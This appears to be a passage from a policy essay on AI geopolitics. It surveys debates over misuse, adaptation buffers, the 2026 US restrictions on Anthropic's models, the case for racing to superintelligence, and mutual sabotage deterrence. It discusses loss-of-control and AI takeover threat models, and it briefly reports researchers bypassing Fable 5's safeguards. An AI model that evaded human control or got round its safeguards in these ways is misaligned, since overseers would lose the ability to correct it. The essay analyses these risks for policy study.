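Fearon's analysis gives leaders a good reason not to panic, but it can't calm them unless they believe it. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who argues against Fearon in the same collection, notes that nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after long development and heavy investment in diplomacy, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might strike on incomplete information.

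Fearon worries more about terrorism. He expects AGI to put biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups, and suggests that the United States and China could cooperate to prevent this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear proliferation. He thinks this would be much harder than preventing nuclear proliferation, because the same biological knowledge has enormous benefits and inspectors would struggle to spot forbidden work.

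### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that advanced models could make it far easier to attack a power grid or release an engineered virus, and that some people would try. But she rejects the conclusion that governments should try to keep such models out of circulation indefinitely.

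Toner reasons that training the best model of the day gets more expensive over time, so few organisations can do it. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing that ability falls quickly. She estimates that it is often only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

Regulators tracking the most advanced AI can therefore concentrate on a few huge data centres, which is why Toner sees some promise in chip export controls. But to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, they have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

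Toner proposes preparing for a dangerous AI ability in the time before it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when experts can clearly see what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when bad actors can do it. If tests show that in six months the best models will be able to guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, and freely available models will catch up six months after that, defenders have a year to prepare.

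Developers can give defenders more time in two ways. They can hold back open versions of new models, which moves the end of the buffer later. They can also forecast better, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, which moves the start earlier. If open models took nine months to catch up and the warning came nine months ahead, defenders in the example would have a year and a half. They could use it to train the staff of water and power companies, build the best models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop treatments that work against many viruses. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

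Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They present it as a complement to restrictions, which become less practical as more developers can build advanced AI.

A buffer may be too short. Narayanan and Kapoor now estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of the best models roughly triples every six months, so defenders preparing for one model would soon face much more capable ones. Toner wrote that she didn't like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval.

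Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He set out this approach, which he calls defensive acceleration or d/acc, in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He would steer money and talent towards these technologies. He prefers defences that people can use without a powerful central authority, because he also fears concentrated power.

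This approach suits a competitive world, because a country that installs better air filters doesn't fall behind in AI. But in *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin also discussed a fallback in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. That would be a new kind of measure, because it would limit the pace of AI.

### What the US government did in June 2026

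In 2026 the US government showed that it could act quickly without new laws. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities and withheld it from wide release. On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Trump's order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also told them to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Together,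 these measures resemble Toner's proposal, since early access gives warning and the help for hospitals and banks makes use of it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to compulsion, using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, which was on public sale, or to Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* mentions reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

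The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was meant to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

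OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". About two weeks later the administration approved a wide launch, according to a report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

These events are strong evidence that a government can stop the sale of a leading AI model within hours, but weaker evidence for the kind of policymaking that Narayanan and Kapoor want. By their criteria, the June order was extraordinary in every respect. Officials disclosed no specific threat, the burden fell on the developer, and the executive branch made the decision without a public process.

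Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, whatever the executive order permits. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicted this when Trump signed the order. Conner accepts that some action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use such a system to punish enemies, noting that the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The administration finished the voluntary scheme in August and kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the scheme covers and whether companies may share them with other governments.

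Much of this criticism concerns how officials used their powers, and leaves room for better rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) considers review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed dual-use technologies for decades. They used to publish thresholds such as encryption key length, so companies knew when the rules applied. The Atlantic Council article recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. Congress could adopt all of this without a new global strategy, and several bills already propose some form of federal regulation.

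Other limits come from international competition. American officials acted against American companies, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such moves could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that export controls lose much of their force once a developer publishes a model's weights. These tools can therefore give a government time, but not much if a foreign company soon releases a similar model for free.

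### Faster progress and loss of control

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed recent forecasts and concluded that gains in AI capability since 2025 had exceeded most of them. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs, which is about how fast people adopt AI, because a model can improve without anyone reorganising a workplace. It is a stronger objection to the idea of an adaptation buffer, because defenders start preparing when they believe a forecast, and they will start late if forecasts underestimate progress.

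Loss of control is a harder problem for the sceptics, because adaptation assumes that humans remain in charge while they adapt. Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She writes that societies have long experience with bad people using new tools but none with machines smarter than themselves, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work in that case. Fearon writes that he has no considered views on AI systems that threaten security on their own. Rendall and colleagues reply that any analysis that ignores this possibility is "drastically incomplete".

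Deterrence may be of little use in that case. It works on governments because their leaders want to keep their cities and power, and Brundage warns that AI systems may not be deterred the way people are.

Fearon offers a partial answer. He argues that if we assume AGI could have any power that physics allows, no defence is possible and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make no sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. He instead asks what a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't predict a coin toss without the necessary information, and its plans would still need factories and the cooperation of many people. These limits would hinder an AI acting on its own as well as a state using one. They make a sudden takeover less likely, but would help less if people had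 already handed the AI control of the factories.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that pre-release tests and export controls "fall far short" of the danger. In his view, these measures treat AI as a weapon that humans control, while the leading companies are trying to build systems that could overpower a state's security forces. Miotti wants an international ban on superintelligence, but he says it is well within the reach of existing statecraft because governments could enforce it with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Governments already use these tools, but international control of a commercial technology before a disaster would be a new kind of policy.

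The timing of the June measures also suits misuse better than loss of control. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so a review just before release can come in time. But the government's 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release, so they would not cover a model that a developer kept for its own use. Control could fail during that internal use, before any release.

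## The case for getting there first

Some people who fear that AGI could escape human control conclude that their own side should hurry to build it. They think someone will build it whatever any one country decides, so a careful democracy should get there first and use its lead to make the technology safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument has four parts.

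1. Someone will build AGI and then superintelligence, because the rewards are too great for every government and company to hold back.
2. The first to reach superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
3. A world led by democracies would be better than one led by a dictatorship.
4. A leader with time to spare can slow down at the dangerous moments, while a leader with a rival close behind cannot.

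Officials in Washington often repeat the claims about dominance and China. They have much less to say about slowing down.

### What the winner might gain

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly.

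He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the loser of the race. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. Fearon disputes this claim, and if he is right, the advantage of coming first is much smaller.

Aschenbrenner makes a separate argument about dictatorship. A dictator has to rely on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a revolt. Obedient machines would remove that check, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, and he doesn't claim that America's are. He wants a world that can still find and correct its mistakes.

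Five months after his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme as its top recommendation to Congress that year (The Washington Times, 2024). In 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) recount in *Against racing to AGI*.

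The language grew stronger in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and that America's large defence budget would not protect it (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Later that month, the news agency IANS reported President Trump as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. He may have meant AI in general, since he had just ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

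Much of what Trump and Bessent say would fit either of two aims. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman distinguish keeping a general technological advantage over China from racing to build superintelligence. A country can have better chips and use AI more widely than its rival without attempting superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman thought in December 2024 that American policy still aimed at the general advantage.

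### How a lead could pay for safety

Aschenbrenner thinks the most dangerous time will be when AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. Developers might then need to stop for six months to check that they can still trust their systems, or switch much of their computing power to alignment research. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. If its rival kept going at the same speed, a country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.

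The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him, since doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain without falling behind. But the present lead may be too short for his plan. The Straits Times describes freely downloadable Chinese models as nearly as powerful as American ones.

Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to widen its lead, starting with better security at the AI companies. He expects China to steal the technology it cannot develop itself, and thinks someone could explain the key ideas behind a leading model in an hour-long call. He also wants the largest data centres to be built in America and AI companies to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

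Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Dario Amodei proposed something similar in 2024, in an essay that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). A coalition of democracies would pressure adversaries with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they were better off joining than competing.

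Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty signed before the race is won would break down. By the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each still had thousands of warheads under arms control, so either side would have gained very little by secretly building some more. If a few months' lead in superintelligence were decisive, a secret crash programme could give one side that lead, and each side would fear that the other had already started one.

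Other arguments for speed don't depend on who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and then criticise, the argument that slowing down AI could also slow down the work that makes it safe, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and may need them as research assistants.

In *Racing toward clarity*, a chapter in the same collection as Fearon's, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between major powers more stable by reducing uncertainty. The longer rivals are unsure what AGI can do, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues cite her chapter for the related possibility that AGI could be less prone than people to the biases and emotions that lead to war by mistake. But they expect a race to increase uncertainty. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, and tests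 of those capabilities are often wrong, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win. Speed might shorten the uncertain period, but a race would also give each side more reason to hide its capabilities.

### Why the plan may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main premises of the race, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that on these assumptions racing is extremely dangerous, even for the country in front.

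If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or a limited strike that they hoped would not start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this risk, and each one undermines the case for racing.

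- The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and there is no need to hurry.
- The leader might keep its project secret. This is unlikely, because a rival could track its buildings, electricity use, supplies and staff.
- The rival might expect to win. But then it must be close behind, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the leading models, America loses its lead, but if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

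Aschenbrenner expects strong temptations to strike first, and he intends the deal with China partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage. But he would offer it only when America was clearly winning, which is when its rivals would be most afraid. Rendall and colleagues give a better reason to doubt that an attack is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

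The premises of the case for racing also make loss of control more likely. For superintelligence to give a decisive advantage, it would have to arrive in a sudden leap, because rivals would have time to catch up or interfere if it came gradually. But a sudden leap gives engineers the least time to adapt their safety methods, and losing control is most dangerous when the AI can defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman argue only that loss of control is more likely if the case for racing is correct, and take no position on how likely it is.

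Supporters of racing can reply that this is what the lead is for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that speed reduces what researchers can learn along the way. If racing doubles the pace, each generation of models is current for half as long, so researchers have less time to study or use it. This weakens the argument that faster AI progress helps alignment, because researchers need time with advanced models as well as access to them. Many safety tests are also meant to show when a developer should stop, so they are of little use to one that can't risk stopping.

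Tegmark goes further and argues that nobody can win. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because he thinks researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He complains that companies mostly train models not to say bad things, when what matters is whether the models have bad goals. He also doubts that any company has a secret plan for controlling AGI, because a company with one would want its rivals to have it too, in case they built AGI first.

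Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with specific goals, such as finding medicines or driving cars. Countries would develop it at full speed under national safety standards. They would hold back AGI until its makers could show, with numbers, that it was safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must.

His argument depends on how likely loss of control is. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a United States that considers the two outcomes equally bad accepts a 10% chance of losing control to avoid a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence. If the chance of losing control were 90%, the same reasoning would favour building only if China were more than 90% likely to build it otherwise. One reader commented on Tegmark's essay that Amodei probably thought lasting authoritarian rule was much more likely than an AI catastrophe, unless someone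 acted to prevent it. People who accept the same reasoning could therefore disagree about whether to race because they estimate the risks differently.

### Power inside the winning country

A decisive advantage over other countries would also be an advantage over people at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that a few people, perhaps in one company or one part of the security establishment, would control superintelligence. They could overpower the rest of the country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence.

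Aschenbrenner's account of dictatorship supports this worry. If obedient machines let a dictator ignore the army and the public, they could let an elected president or a company's chief executive do the same. He hopes America's constitutional limits on power would hold. Katzke and Futerman think a race would weaken those limits, because the work would have to be quick and secret, with no public say in how anyone would use the result. They suggest that an AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Somebody would still have to choose those principles, and a race leaves little time to debate them publicly.

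In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also said that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, so he was not claiming that they operate without legal limits. But Aschenbrenner's case relies on institutions that can restrain a president, including a bad one.

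The best reply is that a democracy, unlike a dictatorship, would at least start with courts, elections and a free press. A democratic victory could therefore still be better on average, but by less than supporters of the race assume. If a democratic winner had an even chance of staying democratic, and a dictatorship had no chance of becoming democratic, the advantage of a democratic victory would be half as large as if democracy were certain to survive. The dangers of racing would be the same.

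### Whether a leader would spend its lead

The plan also requires the leader to give up some of its lead, and there is little evidence that it would. OpenAI is a small test case. Aschenbrenner recalls that the company looked far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 it promised a team working on aligning superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise.

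The U.S. government has shown even less interest in giving up time for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about a safety regime. They point to the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and to job cuts in early 2025 that they say removed most federal employees working on AI. In September 2026 Trump suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Aschenbrenner instead wants America to win so that it has time to be careful.

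On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. IANS reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board, and that the accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. This is progress on checking models, but none of the measures IANS describes would slow development.

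Some company leaders now want to slow down. Amodei, who in 2024 wanted democracies to advance quickly, called in September for a joint slowdown and for negotiations with countries such as China. He said voluntary action by one company would not be enough (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. He said their motives were partly selfish, since they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

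Sacks has a point, because a company that thinks its models are too dangerous can stop working on them. But America's lead over China is held by several companies that are also racing each other. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google could pass it, and the country's lead would have done little for safety. Using that lead to make AI safer would require the companies to slow down together or the government to run a single project. Katzke and Futerman warn that a single project would be easier for an enemy to destroy, and it would also concentrate power the most.

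### Whether a rival would hold back too

One weakness in the case against racing is that a country gains little safety by holding back if its rival carries on. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how their argument changes the incentives. Only the order of the payoffs matters. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the dangers. Finally, they lower the payoff for racing alone, because coming first may not bring dominance.

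| What the two states do | As supporters see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

In the first two versions, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last, if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. This is only just true, because if the rival does race, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0, so even a small doubt about the rival would make racing the better choice. Restraint is clearly better only if they add the extra benefits of cooperation or count extinction as a much greater loss than defeat. They mention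 that difference in losses but leave it out of their numbers.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic because each side's behaviour affects the other's. An American race would give China a reason to race, and American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely. *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) puts this more strongly, arguing that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes.

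There are signs of this in China. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, said his country was so committed to AI leadership because it would never allow anyone to achieve AI dominance. His remarks are weak evidence of government policy, but his reasoning is almost the same as Bessent's.

Katzke and Futerman offer a stronger reply to the fear of cheating. If superintelligence is as dangerous as they argue, a state has no reason to build it secretly unless it thinks its rival is building it too, so moderate trust is enough to prevent cheating. But the argument holds only if leaders believe in the danger. In September Trump told a technology conference that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen". A government that sees a huge prize and little danger has a reason to race even if its rival holds back, so China's leaders would have reason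 to doubt an American promise of restraint, just as Bessent doubts a Chinese one.

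## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Governments that can't trust each other's promises to hold back may turn to threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that if every power expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, when the paper was published.

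### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence project would threaten a state's survival whether it succeeded or failed. A rival that kept control of its superintelligence might be able to disarm everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. The danger from losing control would remain even if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still prevent conquest, because those weapons don't protect a state from a rival's accident.

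Proponents of deterrence most want to deter recursive self-improvement with humans out of the loop, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They fear that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one while human oversight is at its weakest.

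Sabotage would come in steps, known as an escalation ladder. States would begin by spying on each other's projects and interfering with them covertly. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain their ladders in advance, keep discussing the limits, and accept inspections. They also want governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible, since a rival might see that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

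The strategy's two other parts are nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Both rely on familiar tools, but nonproliferation is hard to reconcile with the threat of sabotage. A company would have to guard its models well enough to keep terrorists out, yet leave them open to a rival's intelligence service. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, whereas Aschenbrenner wants those companies to lock everything down.

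Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way, and they recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable. The two claims are easy to confuse, but the prediction could be right even if the recommendation is dangerous, or wrong even if the recommendation is safe.

### Whether anyone could see the trigger

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a country knows when missiles are coming towards it and usually knows who launched them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. They start with MAIM's lack of a clear trigger. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, which strategists call salami slicing, no single step gives China an obvious reason to attack.

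David Abecassis makes the most detailed version of this criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Abecassis points out that a model can become good at AI research without being designed for it, because better programming skills carry over. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it. A foreign government has to judge these abilities from a distance.

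Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A spy with worse access would struggle to tell a company where AI does most of the research from one where it does nearly all of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to risk it. If states misunderstand each other anyway, one can use a small first act of sabotage to signal that the rival has gone too far.

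The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. A country can easily stay well short of destroying another's power grid, because its everyday activities don't bring it close to doing so. But AI companies' ordinary work brings them closer to automated research each month, so a vague limit gives them little idea of when to stop.

They also disagree about whether a rival would have time to respond. Abecassis warns that recursive self-improvement could finish before a rival had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Recent progress at Anthropic is consistent with the slower projections, but its research isn't fully automated yet.

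Inspections would make the trigger clearer, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need inspections to detect them. He would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could detect these activities more easily, but the benefits of advanced AI would arrive later.

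### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage might only slow an AI project down, whereas a nuclear strike almost certainly does terrible damage. But Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are very exposed to sabotage. The data centres are huge and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that protecting all this would take a country time and money, which would itself slow its project down.

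Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND disputed the strategy almost as soon as it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Past sabotage has had limited effects. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers can also go back to a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts a training run. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, where people play the American and Chinese governments, the players often sabotaged each other's projects. He has yet to see sabotage stop AI development in these games, though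 he admits that the sample is small.

Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in 2026 and knocked some American military systems offline, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The strikes show that data centres are vulnerable to missiles, but they came during a war that was already under way, and American AI companies kept releasing better models.

If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so a state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can work without stopping AI development altogether. States could threaten sabotage only over the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, and leave rivals free to develop AI in safer ways.

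In the version of RAND's earlier example where haste cost each country 10, a country that accelerated alone had an 80% chance of coming first. If the careful country uses sabotage to slow its rival, accelerating stops being worthwhile once the rival's chance of coming first falls below 62.5%, so sabotage has to remove only part of the rival's advantage. But if coming first were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the chance would have to fall below about 51%, and sabotage would have to remove almost all of the advantage. Delay therefore deters least when the prize is enormous, as MAIM's supporters assume it is.

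Abecassis therefore expects states to threaten more than the AI project. Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms whoever takes the action even if it succeeds. Threats against a rival's wider economy or armed forces would be punishment. They might work better, but would also be more likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a similar danger if AI projects become resistant to cyberattack. States could then threaten only missile strikes, so every crisis would begin near the highest level of escalation.

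### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A threat has to be believable as well as effective. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target could deter sabotage with threats of its own. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

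In RAND's example, a careful country whose rival accelerates gets a payoff of 26 if it does nothing and 50 if it accelerates too. If sabotage forced the rival back to careful development, the country would get 60, minus the expected damage from retaliation. Sabotage is therefore better than racing only if that expected damage is below 10, the harm from haste that sabotage would prevent. If the harm from haste were 40, sabotage would be better as long as the expected damage stayed below 40. A threat of sabotage is more believable from leaders who fear a catastrophe than from leaders who only fear losing. President Trump, who wants America to win and dismisses the idea of a robot takeover, has more reason to race than to sabotage.

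Delaney has put rough odds on the whole chain of events, taking China as the country that makes the threat.

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

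Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI down in the way Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney presents them as personal judgements, and they don't cover whether a slowdown would last. But Delaney is fairly sympathetic to the argument and still sees a large risk of conflict.

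Many people would also regard an attack on a commercial data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as governments understand the stakes, and they remark that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence against it.

The idea has begun to reach Washington's policy debates, in a form that may make it harder for China to accept. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, considers what the United States should do if China gets close to AGI first. Its options include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes on Chinese data centres, which it calls the most dangerous choice. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* that such talk was no different from terrorism.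 MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries, but China is unlikely to see it that way if Americans discuss sabotage mainly as a way to keep their lead.

Covert sabotage would avoid much of the outrage, but it makes a poor warning. Engineers may take a failed training run for a bug, and the rival's leaders may never hear of it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who attacked, since the risk of losing the project is enough. That may be true of the general risk, but a state can't use sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line unless the rival notices the sabotage and knows who did it and why. Rendall and colleagues add that a country might overestimate its strength going into a crisis because it doesn't know that an enemy has already broken into its systems.

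### Whether waiting is safe

Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has submarines and other forces that would survive a first strike, so neither gains by going first or loses by waiting. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it relies on a constant readiness to strike first.

Under MAIM, a state that waits too long to sabotage a rival's project may lose its chance, because a superintelligence might be able to block any attempt. The builder has an incentive to finish before its rivals act, because it might then be safe from sabotage. Rehman and colleagues feared that both sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

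A 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from the builder's side. It argues that the advantage of being first is so great that each country has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before its rival does. This is the "suicide region" that Tan describes. MAIM is meant to stop a project before that point, but expecting an attack might lead a government to rush its system into use.

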